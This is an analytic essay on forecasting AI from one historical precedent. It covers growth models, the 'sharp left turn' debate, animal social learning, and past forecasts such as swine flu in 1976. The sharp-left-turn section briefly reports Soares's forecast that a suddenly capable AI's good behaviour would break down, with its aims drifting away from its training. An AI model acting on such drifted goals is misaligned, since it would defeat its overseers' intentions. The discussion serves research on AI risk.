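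*A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, makes a similar point about the real economy. It argues that if better data ruled out a smooth acceleration, the most natural replacement would be Hanson's modes, which also imply a dramatic change this century. It concedes that this forecast would be weaker, because there is no strong reason to expect modes to follow a regular pattern. Garfinkel largely agrees, saying that if we were sure growth had jumped twice, a natural outside view would give more than a 50 percent chance of at least one more jump.

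### How good the early figures are

In the invented economy, the hyperbola and the single break differ most in the middle of the record. Six hundred years ago, output would have been 6.3 on the hyperbola and 3.3 with the single break. A historian whose estimates could be wrong by a factor of two could not tell which was right.

Estimates of the real economy are often worse than that. Garfinkel found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas is the standard source for early population, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Early output figures add little independent information, because researchers mostly calculate them by multiplying population by an income close to subsistence. For 10,000 BC, for example, Roodman multiplies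 four million people by $400 each.

The figure for the year 1 matters especially. In Roodman's data, world output rose 49-fold in the 10,000 years before then, or 0.04 percent a year, and 3.5-fold in the next 1,500, or 0.08 percent a year. The growth rate therefore seems to have doubled long before the industrial revolution, as the hyperbolic description requires. But the population estimate for the year 1 in a widely used database has an uncertainty of plus or minus 75 percent. If we raise output in that year by 75 percent and leave the other figures alone, growth is about 0.045 percent a year in both periods.

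Garfinkel also looked at archaeological estimates, which infer population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. In several regions, population seems to have surged when intensive farming began, rather than growing steadily faster, and he considered this weak evidence against hyperbolic growth. The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that such remains can track population when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. Garfinkel gave about a one in three chance that these data can't help us choose between the descriptions at all. His main conclusion was that we know very little about growth before modern times.

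Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel had looked for growth rates that rose in proportion to the size of the economy, as Kremer's estimate of B, about 1, implies. But output becomes infinite in finite time for any B above 0, so evidence against Kremer's value doesn't count against Roodman's estimate of 0.55. Garfinkel accepted this criticism. His own estimate of B, from population figures up to 1700, had a confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value but allows for slowing growth, constant growth, or accelerating growth with B very close to Roodman's estimate.

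Roodman also tested whether errors in the early data would change his result. Reducing the early figures, with the largest cuts for the most uncertain dates, lowered B to 0.49 and moved the median date from 2047 to 2050. Raising them in the same way gave a B of 0.62 and a median date of 2043. This is reassuring if historians have consistently guessed too high or too low, but less so if the errors are in the figures for single dates, such as the year 1, which could create or hide an acceleration.

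Another of Roodman's tests counts against his own model. He fitted it only to data up to 1700 and simulated the following 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. When he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time using all the earlier data, output was again above the 90th percentile. Three such results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the past, and Roodman says growth may well accelerate in episodes.

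Christiano thought smooth acceleration should still be the default because it needs fewer parameters than a series of modes and because growth clearly did accelerate after 1500, the only period with reasonably good data. Garfinkel answered that a sudden change in one country would also look gradual in world totals as it spread to others. The one-off spread of maize and potatoes from the Americas also raised populations elsewhere after 1500. Garfinkel puts more weight on how differently foraging, farming and industrial societies work, and on the fact that most economic historians describe a break.

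The figures from before 1500 can't settle this disagreement. The number of cases a forecaster counts will therefore depend heavily on whether they trust simple equations more than historians' accounts.

### The slowdown after about 1960

The best recent evidence is that growth stopped speeding up over the last sixty years. In Roodman's data, world output grew by 5.0 percent a year in the 1960s, 3.1 percent in the 1980s and 1990s, and between 3.5 and 4 percent from 2000 to 2019. If output had followed a smooth hyperbola with his estimate of B and an end date of 2047, growth would have reached 6.5 percent a year by 2019.

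The usual explanation is that the feedback loop broke when extra output stopped producing extra people to have ideas. Richer societies used to have more surviving children, but in the twentieth century, families began to have fewer children as incomes rose. One theory is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents invested more in each child. Women had about 5.0 children on average in the early 1950s and about 2.5 in the late 2010s. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and had halved by 2020. New ideas may also have become harder to find.

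Kremer's theory can accommodate this explanation, but a forecaster who extrapolated the equation would not have expected it. The slowdown is also stronger evidence than sixty years might suggest. If growth tends to accelerate once every few doublings, as Christiano proposes, we should measure time in doublings rather than years. World output doubled about three times between 1960 and 2019 without an acceleration, roughly as many doublings as in the 8,000 years after 10,000 BCE.

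Hanson's preferred version of the growth-mode model has done little better. He interpreted the doubling time when he was writing, about 15 years, as a stage in a slow transition towards 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12 percent a year. Instead, world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. His four-mode version, in which industry's doubling time is 15 years, was much closer, but it is also the version that makes the speed of the next mode so uncertain.

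The slowdown fits a one-off transition best, since nothing would keep growth accelerating once the change was complete. But a transition to a constant growth rate doesn't explain why growth fell from 5 percent to 3. Some people therefore suggest the industrial revolution was the steep part of an S-shaped curve. If there are only so many transformative inventions and we have already made most of them, growth will eventually fall towards zero.

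Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, offer another reason to expect slower growth. They find strong evidence, across countries and periods, that total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital) grows by a steady amount, rather than by a steady percentage as economists usually assume. Their statistical method favours this model even when they give it a low prior probability. Growth by a steady amount means that the percentage falls over time, since adding 1 to 100 is growth of 1 percent but adding 1 to 200 is only half a percent. If output in the invented economy grew like this, it would be 300 after 200 years, compared with 739 under a constant percentage.

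This is evidence against the view that modern economies normally grow exponentially. It is weaker evidence about transitions, because growth by a steady amount describes a period in which the underlying process stays the same, and a transition would change that process.

### Why Britain was first

A forecaster who accepts that there was a break still needs to know what caused it. In *Industrial Revolution in England and France* (1977), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts argued that historians may be mistaken to look for the cause in whatever distinguished Britain from its neighbours, as they often have. Inventing is partly a matter of luck, and a few inventions in cotton spinning mattered enormously. Britain made them first, but that doesn't prove it was more likely to, and France's chances might have been as good or better.

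The fact that Britain industrialised before France is only weak evidence that it was certain to do so. Suppose one historian thinks Britain was certain to industrialise first, and another thinks the two countries had equal chances. The outcome had a probability of 1 on the first view and 0.5 on the second, so by Bayes' rule it favours the first by only 2 to 1. If the second historian had instead thought France was the favourite by 2 to 1, the outcome would favour the first view by only 3 to 1. Yet this outcome is the reason people look for causes among the things that only Britain had.

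Roodman's simulations suggest that luck could have mattered on a larger scale too. He ran the same model 20 times from the same starting point in 10,000 BCE. In one run the economy took off by 3000 BCE, while in others it still had not by 5000 CE. This doesn't show that real history was so random, since the amount of randomness in the model was estimated from the same doubtful data. But if the model is even roughly right, the date of the industrial revolution contains little information about what caused it.

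Robert Allen, another economic historian, attributes Britain's lead to specific causes. As Garfinkel summarises Allen's account, expanding trade made England prosperous and pushed up wages, while large and accessible coal deposits made energy very cheap. English employers therefore had an unusually strong reason to replace workers with machines. Trade and manufacturing also encouraged people to learn to read and calculate, which helped them improve the machines. Once growth began to come from new technology instead of trade, it could sustain itself and spread to other countries.

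This directly answers Crafts, because it explains why people were looking for such inventions in Britain in particular. Allen calculated that the spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning cotton, was a good investment at British wages but not at French ones. If so, a French inventor with the same idea would have had little reason to develop it. Luck could still have determined which British inventor succeeded and when.

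Evidence of this kind comes from inside the case, so it is more informative than the fact that Britain was first. However, historians disagree about the explanation. Joel Mokyr emphasises attitudes to useful knowledge. Others point to Europe's division into many competing states, which could each try different laws and institutions and copy whatever worked. Christiano complained that there are too many such explanations. If half a dozen conditions all mattered, either they all changed at about the same time, which needs explaining, or growth should have risen gradually as each one changed.

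Britain's lead also poses a problem for the theory that more people mean more ideas. China had about 30 times as many people and was similarly advanced, but historians generally think its technology hardly progressed in the same period. Supporters of the theory can reply that it applies to the world as a whole, and that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves the theory unable to explain why growth took off in one place and not another.

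Counting the economies that did not take off helps in estimating how likely a take-off was. Participants in the discussion of Garfinkel's post named imperial Rome, Song and early modern China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire as advanced economies that never industrialised on their own. If they all had a real chance, the fact that only Britain succeeded suggests that take-offs are difficult. No later take-off could be independent of Britain's. Germany, Japan and South Korea could all copy existing technology, so they provide evidence about how quickly industry spreads but very little about how often an economy takes off unaided.

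The disagreement between Crafts and Allen matters most for the mechanistic approach. If Crafts is right, Britain's peculiarities are a poor guide to the next transition. If Allen is right, it would make sense to look for places where labour is expensive compared with the machines that could replace it. Economists can observe these relative costs in firms today.

### Whether AI could raise growth sharply

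Many arguments that AI will accelerate growth rely on AI restoring the broken link in the feedback loop. If AI systems can do research, people can use extra output to build more AI researchers, even if the human population stops growing. According to the Cold Takes post, most mainstream models of economic growth imply explosive growth if machines can do all the work in research and production. The models' assumptions about technology lead to this conclusion, not ancient population figures, so Garfinkel's criticisms weaken one source of support for it without refuting it.

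Whether machines will take over all that work is a separate question. An earlier report for Open Philanthropy considers the objections that limits to automation will prevent explosive growth and that growth of 30 percent a year is far outside anything the world economy has experienced. The report replies that growth has sped up greatly over history for reasons nobody fully understands, so 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another acceleration. That is a good argument against giving explosive growth a probability near zero, but it doesn't establish what the probability should be.

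Hanson's equation implies that the next growth mode should already exist as a small part of the economy growing much faster than the rest, which gives forecasters something more specific to look for. If a largely automated sector grows by 50 percent a year while everything else grows by 3 percent, it adds half a percentage point to overall growth when it makes up 1 percent of the economy. Economists could easily mistake that for an ordinary good year. About six years later, the sector makes up 10 percent of the economy and adds 5 points, and two years after that it adds nearly 10.

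Hanson's possible example from the last transition is the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750. The world economy at that time took about a century to double. Someone who noticed the difference might have guessed how fast the industrial economy would grow. But they would have needed a reason to pick journals from everything else that was growing quickly, and Hanson says that such processes almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy limits them.

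## The origin of culture: whether the cause is understood well enough to transfer

Historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, but Quintin Pope (2023) believes he has found what caused human culture to emerge. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he argues that AI development lacks this cause, so forecasters should stop using the origin of culture as a precedent. His critics doubt both that anyone knows the cause and that knowing it would make the precedent irrelevant.

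### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicts that some AI system will eventually start to work well far outside its training and will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this a "sharp left turn". His precedent is humans, who reached the Moon even though natural selection never bred them for rocket engineering. They now far outperform other animals on measures such as airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity.

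Soares also expects the system's good behaviour to break down at the same time. Selection shaped our ancestors to leave descendants, but once people could reason about reproduction, they invented condoms. This second forecast, about what a suddenly capable system would want, has had its own debate. For example, Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticises a central argument of the book that Soares later wrote with Yudkowsky. The dispute about culture is mostly about the first forecast, that abilities will grow abruptly.

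Soares lists the invention of culture among his critics' explanations for the human jump, but doesn't endorse it himself. These critics add that an AI built inside our culture couldn't gain the same advantage over us. Soares also argues, without relying on the human precedent, that many different training tasks teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately. Losing the precedent would therefore weaken his forecast without refuting it.

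### Pope's explanation

Pope argues that in most species, what an animal learns during its life dies with it, and only changes in the genes carry over to the next generation. Humans can also pass on some of what they have learned, which matters because brains learn much faster than species evolve.

To estimate the difference, he assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments, or updates, per second. Over a 20-year generation that comes to about 1.2 billion updates, while genetic evolution makes one. Suppose that people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn:

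1.2 billion / 10,000 = 120,000

Culture would then advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as the genes. Brains had been learning all along, but nearly all of that learning was lost. On this account, the human jump happened because culture let some of it accumulate.

Pope finds no comparable surplus in AI. To create one, developers would have to build a learner inside a slower process that adjusts the learner's design, let it learn billions of times faster than that process, and, before each adjustment, delete what it had learned. Nobody would do this, because it would waste nearly all the computation. The closest method he discusses used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation.

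Developers discard the computation spent on earlier models when they train each new model from scratch. Pope replies that each leading model uses far more computation than the one before. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only about 11 percent as much as the newest, so recovering their computation would add little. The discarded share would be larger if models stopped growing, but even a hundred old models of equal size would supply only a factor of 100, which is far less than 100,000.

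He concludes more generally that if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and AI development lacks it, we should not refer to evolution at all when forecasting how fast AI will develop, even as an illustration. He compares evolution to a company whose cars sometimes explode. Investigators discover that "insane space clowns" run the company and use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers don't need to worry that cars in general tend to explode, because they can leave out the landmines.

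Pope does not rule out very fast progress, because AI systems might take over AI research or gather new training data much faster than human scientists can. He expects either development to cause a smaller jump than culture did, and he wants people to forecast both from evidence about AI.

### Whether an explained precedent is still evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz objects that we would consider a sudden jump in AI less likely if civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, so its actual history must make a jump more likely. He adds that Pope's rule, applied consistently, would eliminate most arguments from historical cases.

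Mowshowitz is right about the probabilities, but Pope could agree and still keep his rule. To see how, suppose that a forecaster gives a 30 percent prior to the hypothesis that learning systems have a general tendency to jump in ability. If human evolution contained Pope's hidden surplus, a jump was certain with or without such a tendency. If there was no surplus, a jump had a probability of 0.9 with the tendency and 0.2 without it. The forecaster also thinks that the tendency and the surplus have nothing to do with each other. Then:

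| What the forecaster knows about human history | Probability of a general tendency |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| Abilities grew smoothly | 5% |
| Abilities jumped, and there was no surplus | 66% |
| Abilities jumped, and there was a surplus | 30% |

A smooth history would have lowered the probability to 5 percent, as Mowshowitz says. But in this example, history could have been smooth only if there had been no surplus. Once the forecaster knows there was a surplus, the jump is certain under both hypotheses. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the forecast returns to 30 percent, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

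The precedent stops being evidence for the general tendency only if the forecaster is certain of the explanation. Someone who has seen the jump and is 80 percent sure that there was a surplus should assign the general tendency a probability of 37 percent, and someone who is 50 percent sure should assign it 48 percent. Pope's rule is therefore sound as a conditional, and it follows naturally from Norton's view that facts about causes are what justify an inference. How much the rule changes a forecast depends on how sure the forecaster is of the cause.

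A precedent whose cause we understand can also be evidence about a different question. Mowshowitz points out that if a company had dominated the car market while using landmines as hubcaps, we would learn something about how far to trust carmakers. Similarly, if Pope is right about evolution, a learning process can run for hundreds of millions of years with a huge unused surplus. That is a reason to look for other surpluses in AI, even if AI lacks the one that culture released.

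Mill's difficulty of finding the right description arises here, because whether AI development shares the cause may depend on how broadly we describe it. AI development seems to lack the cause if the cause was that learners died and took their knowledge with them. But if it was that fast learners could not keep what they learned, the chatbots of 2023 had something similar. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit noted at the time that when a user explained something new to GPT-4, the model did not retain it in the next conversation.

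Mowshowitz also thinks that Pope's two routes to fast progress closely resemble what culture did. AI systems that improve AI research are like people who find better ways to teach, and AI systems that collect training data are like people who create lessons for their children. Pope concedes a vague similarity but says that neither route would suddenly release an optimiser many times faster than anything before it. Mowshowitz asks why that would be necessary, since many copies of an AI researcher working at machine speed might speed up research by orders of magnitude without any billionfold surplus. People can now check this possibility against measurements of AI research.

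### Whether anyone knows the cause

Kulveit argues that Pope's rule doesn't apply because we do not understand the human jump. Animals pass on much more than genes. His list includes:

- chemical changes that affect which genes are active
- teaching and imitation
- microbes that parents give to their young
- conditions before birth
- hormonal, chemical and bioelectric signals
- altered surroundings, such as a beaver's dam

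Imitation alone might carry a lot of information. In two areas of the monkey cortex, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. Kulveit finds it suspicious that such a large surplus was still there for humans to use if passing on learning was so valuable and animals already had the equipment for it.

He suggests that our ancestors may have used these channels as much as was worthwhile, until something else made it worth passing on more. Perhaps copied behaviours began to spread like an infection, with each person passing a behaviour to more than one other person on average. Those behaviours could then evolve in their own right, and this second evolutionary process might have led to the use of fire, language and trade.

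Kulveit illustrates the difference with a fantasy world in which repeating a particular 128-bit string casts a spell that gives an ancestor a 50 percent fitness advantage. There are about 3 × 10^38 possible strings of that length, so a species could be able to remember and pass on the right string for millions of years without coming across it. When somebody does, abilities jump, although the species' capacity to transmit knowledge has not changed.

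If the real jump was anything like this, another could still happen even though AI systems already inherit human knowledge. Kulveit thinks our ignorance is, if anything, a reason to expect abrupt change. But the fantasy shows only that such a cause is possible, and he doesn't estimate how probable it is.

A commenter on his post replied that the other channels are far weaker than speech. A beaver's dam changes the surroundings of the next generation without teaching it how to build one, and copying an action doesn't reveal why it works. The commenter proposed amending Pope's account to say that animals fail to keep improving what they pass on, rather than that they pass on nothing. This makes the account more plausible, but to apply it to AI we would have to ask whether AI systems can keep improving the knowledge they inherit, not only whether they inherit it.

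Modern people are also a poor guide to what started culture. Children learn far more from others than young chimpanzees do, but some ten thousand generations of culture would have favoured good learners whatever the original cause was. Kulveit makes a similar point about dogs. Chihuahuas are much more loyal and harmless than wolves, but this does not show that their ancestors had a hidden surplus of loyalty.

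There may also have been more than one jump. A commenter on Pope's essay counts two, the first when humans began to behave in recognisably modern ways and the second when they took up farming. Passing on knowledge might explain the first, but people had been doing that long before they farmed.

### What chimpanzees and bumblebees can learn

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance to accumulated know-how more than to individual cleverness. Well-equipped European explorers starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because they lacked local knowledge and couldn't work it out in time.

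Some researchers think that only humans can copy know-how that they could not have invented on their own. According to their "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, each ape could discover a traditional behaviour such as nut-cracking alone, perhaps after others have drawn its attention to the nuts. Two experiments, both published on 6 March 2024, tested whether animals can copy behaviour that they could not have invented alone.

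van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They gave each group a box that dispensed peanuts. To get them, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring and put the ball into a hole in it. About 75 balls lay around each box. No chimpanzee succeeded in three months, and keepers found no balls inside the boxes during the following eight months either.

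The researchers then trained one female from each group and let the others watch. Within two months, 14 more chimpanzees had learned to use the box. All of them had seen it done at close range at least nine times, and those who had seen more successes tended to learn sooner. Another chimpanzee watched 289 times without learning how. The experiment doesn't show whether the learners copied the whole technique or picked up simpler clues, such as which objects mattered.

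Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, used a box containing sugar solution. A bee had to push aside a blue tab, for no reward, before it could push a red tab that uncovered the food. Two colonies had these boxes for 12 days and a third for 24, and no bee opened one. Bees could solve an easier problem by exploring, since 13 bees in two other colonies had learned to open a one-step box without a demonstrator. The researchers could teach the two-step sequence only by temporarily putting a reward under the blue tab.

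Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the full sequence for opening the box by foraging alongside a trained bee, without being rewarded for the first step. All five had demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in a single movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned to open the box. The successful bees may have followed their demonstrators so closely that they made the same movement, which would require much less than understanding how the box works.

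A bumblebee colony in a temperate climate usually lasts only one generation. The young queens that survive it have had little chance to learn from experienced foragers, so any progress would start again from nothing each year, which is the waste that Pope describes. Honeybee colonies can last for years, so they would be a better place to look for accumulation.

Chimpanzees are harder for him to explain, because they live for decades alongside their young. By his arithmetic, a species that kept only one part in ten million of what its members learned would still change 120 times as fast through culture as through genes. If chimpanzees keep even that much, something besides transmission must be preventing rapid cultural change. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think transmission is unlikely to be the bottleneck for cumulative culture in other animals. However, their chimpanzees learned a single trick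 that humans had taught the demonstrators, and the experiment did not test whether they could improve on it.

Henrich suggests a start-up problem as one possible obstacle. A large brain for learning from others uses a lot of energy, and it is useful only if the others know a lot worth learning. They won't know much until several generations of good learners have accumulated knowledge. Most species would never get past this stage, but one that did could progress quickly, because more knowledge would favour better learners, who would in turn preserve more of it. AI systems that train on human writing don't face this problem, because they begin with plenty to learn.

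### When accumulation began

If the cause was a single change, the archaeological record might show when it happened. ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology* reports that the stone-tool evidence for cumulative culture by 600,000 years ago comes from 62 tool-making sequences at 57 sites. In *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, Paige and Perreault coded tools for the presence or absence of 33 techniques. Before 1.8 million years ago, the sequences were short enough for apes or inexperienced volunteers to manage, and they became much longer only in the last 600,000 years.

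Hominins had been making tools for much longer. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps between dated African sites with Oldowan tools, the simple flakes and cores that hominins were making by 2.9 million years ago. They found none long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the knowledge. If each generation learned from the one before, transmission began some two million years before tools became complex, so transmission alone can't have been enough to make them complex. But a novice can make tools this simple, so hominins might instead have reinvented them repeatedly, which would also leave no gap.

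ASU News notes that fire, hearths and tools with handles also became more common in the period when complexity rose. Colagè and d'Errico infer from the practices they studied that people could already explain things to one another by 600,000 years ago, perhaps by combining gestures with speech. Other evidence points to a much later change. *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* finds that people began to live in a wider range of African habitats about 70,000 years ago. Andrea Manica, who worked on that research, told The New York Times (2025) that it "probably was not just one magical adaptation".

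Key describes a long feedback between bodies and tools, which would make any single starting date misleading. A hand bone from 1.42 million years ago has a small projection that stabilises the middle finger under heavy loads, which would have helped its owner use large hand-axes. The oldest known hand-axes are more than 300,000 years older. Hominins may have needed this feature before they could make such tools, or generations of tool use may have favoured individuals who had it. Key thinks it will be hard to tell which came first without better evidence.

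How abrupt the change looks also depends on the unit of time. The 600,000 years since tools became complex are short by evolutionary standards but span about 30,000 human generations. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, found that artefacts seem to change faster when archaeologists measure them over shorter intervals. Archaeologists tend to measure recent periods over shorter intervals, which can exaggerate the acceleration.

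### How much faster culture is

Perreault also measured the speed that Pope had to estimate from first principles. He compared 573 rates of change in measurements of artefacts, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots, with 503 in measurements of animals' bodies. Over a year, a typical measurement changed by 2.2 percent for artefacts and 1.5 percent for animals. Over a thousand years, the figures were 42 percent and 6 percent. On a logarithmic scale, artefacts therefore changed about six times as fast as animals' bodies over a millennium.

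Perreault got a much larger number when he looked at where people live. *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* (Perreault, 2026) uses maps of nearly 6,000 mammal species to estimate how much evolution mammals usually need to occupy a given area. A typical group of mammals would have taken 88 million years, and split into some 2,200 species, to spread as widely as humans did in under 300,000 years, according to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*.

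Neither number measures ability directly, since a longer arrowhead is not necessarily a better one and the size of our range does not measure our skill in mathematics or medicine. But both numbers are far below 100,000, which weakens one part of Pope's argument. He thinks AI can't repeat the human jump because AI has no surplus of anything like that size. If culture in practice made people adapt a few hundred times faster, an AI developer would not need a billionfold surplus to produce something comparable.

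Nor do the measurements show that culture was the decisive change. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution and was not part of the research, told Scientific American that the key might instead be cooperation, language, individual intelligence or a combination of these. Researchers have proposed several other causes, and each would transfer to AI differently:

- **Population.** *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* describes a feedback in which larger populations sustain more culture and more culture supports larger populations. This can produce two stable states, one small and simple and the other large and complex. An AI forecaster would then want to know how many systems share their discoveries, and whether that number could cross a threshold.
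- **Weaker instincts.** *Did Down‐Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene‐Culture Coevolution?* considers whether genetic changes that weakened some instincts made room for learned behaviour. It is hard to see what this would correspond to in AI.
- **Language.** If language made the difference, AI systems that learn from text have had it from the start, and the precedent gives little reason to expect another jump.

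*Game-Changing Innovations* notes that archaeologists still debate why long periods of little change in stone tools ended in sudden shifts. Kulveit's doubts about the cause therefore have solid support among archaeologists, but there is much less support for his more specific suggestion that the jump was like finding a lucky string.

### Selecting ideas and building on them

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, gives the argument a new basis. He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope's account of culture is incomplete. In his view, progress requires people to come up with ideas and pass them on, select the ones that work, and keep building on the results. Pope explains how humans differ from other animals in passing ideas on, and rightly says that AI systems resemble humans in this respect, but he leaves out selection and accumulation.

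Byrnes's example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new information. This is possible because they can tell which ideas make sense, and that judgment improves with practice. An AI system can do something similar in formal mathematics, where software can check each proof, but no such software exists for military strategy, law or running a business.

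Pope expects a shortage of new data to limit how far AI systems can improve themselves in an unfamiliar field. Byrnes replies that some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement, because they have better ideas about what to measure and what the results mean. He adds that published papers often contain useful data that nobody has analysed properly. If he is right, counting an AI system's experiments would be a poor way to predict its progress.

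Byrnes separates the human precedent from evolution by imagining a designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago, gives them drives such as hunger and curiosity, and leaves them alone. Ev returns today to find ice cream, contraception and video games. The story has no slow outer process that deletes what each generation learns, so Pope's objection to the evolutionary comparison doesn't apply. But people with much the same brains still transformed their world by selecting ideas and building on them. Byrnes expects future AI systems to be able to do this in every field, so he thinks the precedent is still relevant.

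This forecast is mechanistic like Pope's but is based on a different cause. It shares a weakness with Pope's, because the archaeological record doesn't show that selection and accumulation were what our ancestors had lacked. The experiments with chimpanzees and bumblebees fit the idea, since the animals learned a difficult skill but showed no sign of building on it. However, the researchers gave them little opportunity to do so.

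In January 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available AI models did not have all three abilities to any significant degree. A person who notices a mistake can permanently correct the belief, and a scientific community can correct its textbooks, but a model could keep a correction only within one conversation or until its developers retrained it. He also noted that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself, though he warned that his information might already be out of date. AI has since proved such conjectures. But Byrnes expected automatic checking to help AI advance in mathematics, so those proofs are a weak test of whether it can make similar advances in fields without such checking.

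He guesses that the transition will be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years. That is much slower than in the most dramatic versions of the sharp left turn and would leave some time to observe the change. If Pope is right, AI systems that can keep and build on their own discoveries should still need a lot of new data when they enter a new field, whereas if Byrnes is right, they should be able to keep improving with much less.

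## How forecasts from one precedent have turned out

Forecasters have sometimes had to predict something new from little more than one past case. Four instances where we know what happened next are unusually well documented: American jobs after the Second World War, an influenza scare in 1976, early nuclear explosions and the recent progress of AI. We can use these cases to see where the errors arose, but not to estimate how often such forecasts fail, because few people write up an uneventful success in as much detail as a failure. Economists dissected the 1945 forecasts because they had been so wrong, and the US government commissioned a study of its 1976 vaccination programme because it had gone badly.

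### American jobs after the war

In the summer of 1945, the United States had about 12 million people in uniform and millions more making weapons. Economists at the government's reconversion office expected unemployment to reach about 8 million by the following spring. The economist Paul Samuelson had warned in 1943 that a hasty demobilisation could bring "the greatest period of unemployment and industrial dislocation which any economy has ever faced". The armed forces then shrank by about 9 million people in a year, and the federal government cut its spending by more than half within two years. Yet unemployment peaked at about 2.7 million and averaged just under 4 percent of the labour force in 1946.

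The precedent was the economy between the wars. Detailed national accounts went back only to 1929, so nearly all the peacetime data came from the Depression and the partial recovery after it. The forecasters estimated what governments and businesses would spend, used the prewar relation between income and consumer spending to work out total output, and then calculated how many workers that output would require.

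In this kind of calculation, a small early error grows, because one person's spending is another person's income. Suppose that people spend 60 cents of each extra dollar of national income, and the rest goes to savings and taxes. An extra dollar of spending then raises income by:

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 dollars

A forecaster who underestimates the initial spending by $8 billion will underestimate output by $20 billion. At the time, $20 billion was about a tenth of American output, or more than 5 million jobs, and the official forecast was off by roughly that much.

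The economist Lawrence Klein examined the failure in *A Post-Mortem on Transition Predictions of National Product* (1946). A central cause was the forecasters' use of the prewar relation between income and spending. Households had saved about a quarter of their after-tax income at the height of the war, when there was little to buy and carmakers had stopped making civilian cars. After the war, people spent a much larger share of their income than the forecasters had assumed. Unemployment also stayed low because many women and older workers left paid work and about a million veterans went to college.

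Klein, who had been in the minority expecting strong demand, thought that better models would have predicted it. But it is easier to identify the missing variable once we know the outcome. The wartime savings were well known in 1945, but forecasters couldn't learn from the 1930s how quickly people would spend them, because households in the 1930s had never been in that position.

The aftermath of the First World War would have been a better precedent than the Depression for forecasters in 1945. After that war, the American economy had a short recession, a boom and then a severe slump in 1920–21. It followed the same sequence after 1945, except that the second downturn was mild and didn't start until the end of 1948. But the Depression looked more relevant in 1945 because it was more recent, had better data and had lasted until the Second World War ended it.

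### The swine flu programme

In early 1976, influenza spread through the army base at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and a young soldier died. Some recruits had a virus like those that circulate in pigs, and virologists thought it was related to the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. That March, the US health secretary, David Mathews, wrote in a memo that "the projections are that this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976". By the estimates then in use, the 1918 pandemic had killed about half a million Americans, and the population had since doubled, so scaling the 1918 deaths by population also gives about one million. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million.

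The outbreak never spread beyond Fort Dix. By December, health workers had vaccinated more than 40 million people. The government stopped the programme that month because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg investigated the 1976 US decision to vaccinate against swine flu in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They criticised the experts for trusting too much in theories based on little evidence. One theory was that pandemics came about once a decade. The last two had started in 1957 and 1968, so another seemed nearly due. Nobody had pressed the experts for the probability of a pandemic, and the estimates they recalled afterwards were well below 50%.

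The 1918 precedent showed how bad such a pandemic could be, but the memo treated it as evidence that one was coming. To estimate the chance of a pandemic, officials needed to know how often a pig virus infects a few people and then dies out. Doctors had seen occasional human infections, but hardly anyone was looking for them, so there was no reliable count.

Hindsight can make this decision look worse than it was. Even if the chance of a pandemic was only 5 percent, the expected toll was 50,000 lives, and a fully effective vaccine would have cost $2,700 per expected life saved. Making the vaccine was reasonable at those odds, and if the pandemic had come, people would probably now cite the memo as an example of foresight.

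One criticism that doesn't depend on the outcome is that officials chose in a single decision to make the vaccine and give it to everyone, when they could have stored it and waited for a second outbreak. They answered that influenza might spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people, so vaccinating early would do more good than storing the vaccine. Past pandemics provided some evidence about how fast influenza could spread. But Neustadt and Fineberg found that officials had not worked out in advance what would make them reconsider, and months passed without another outbreak.

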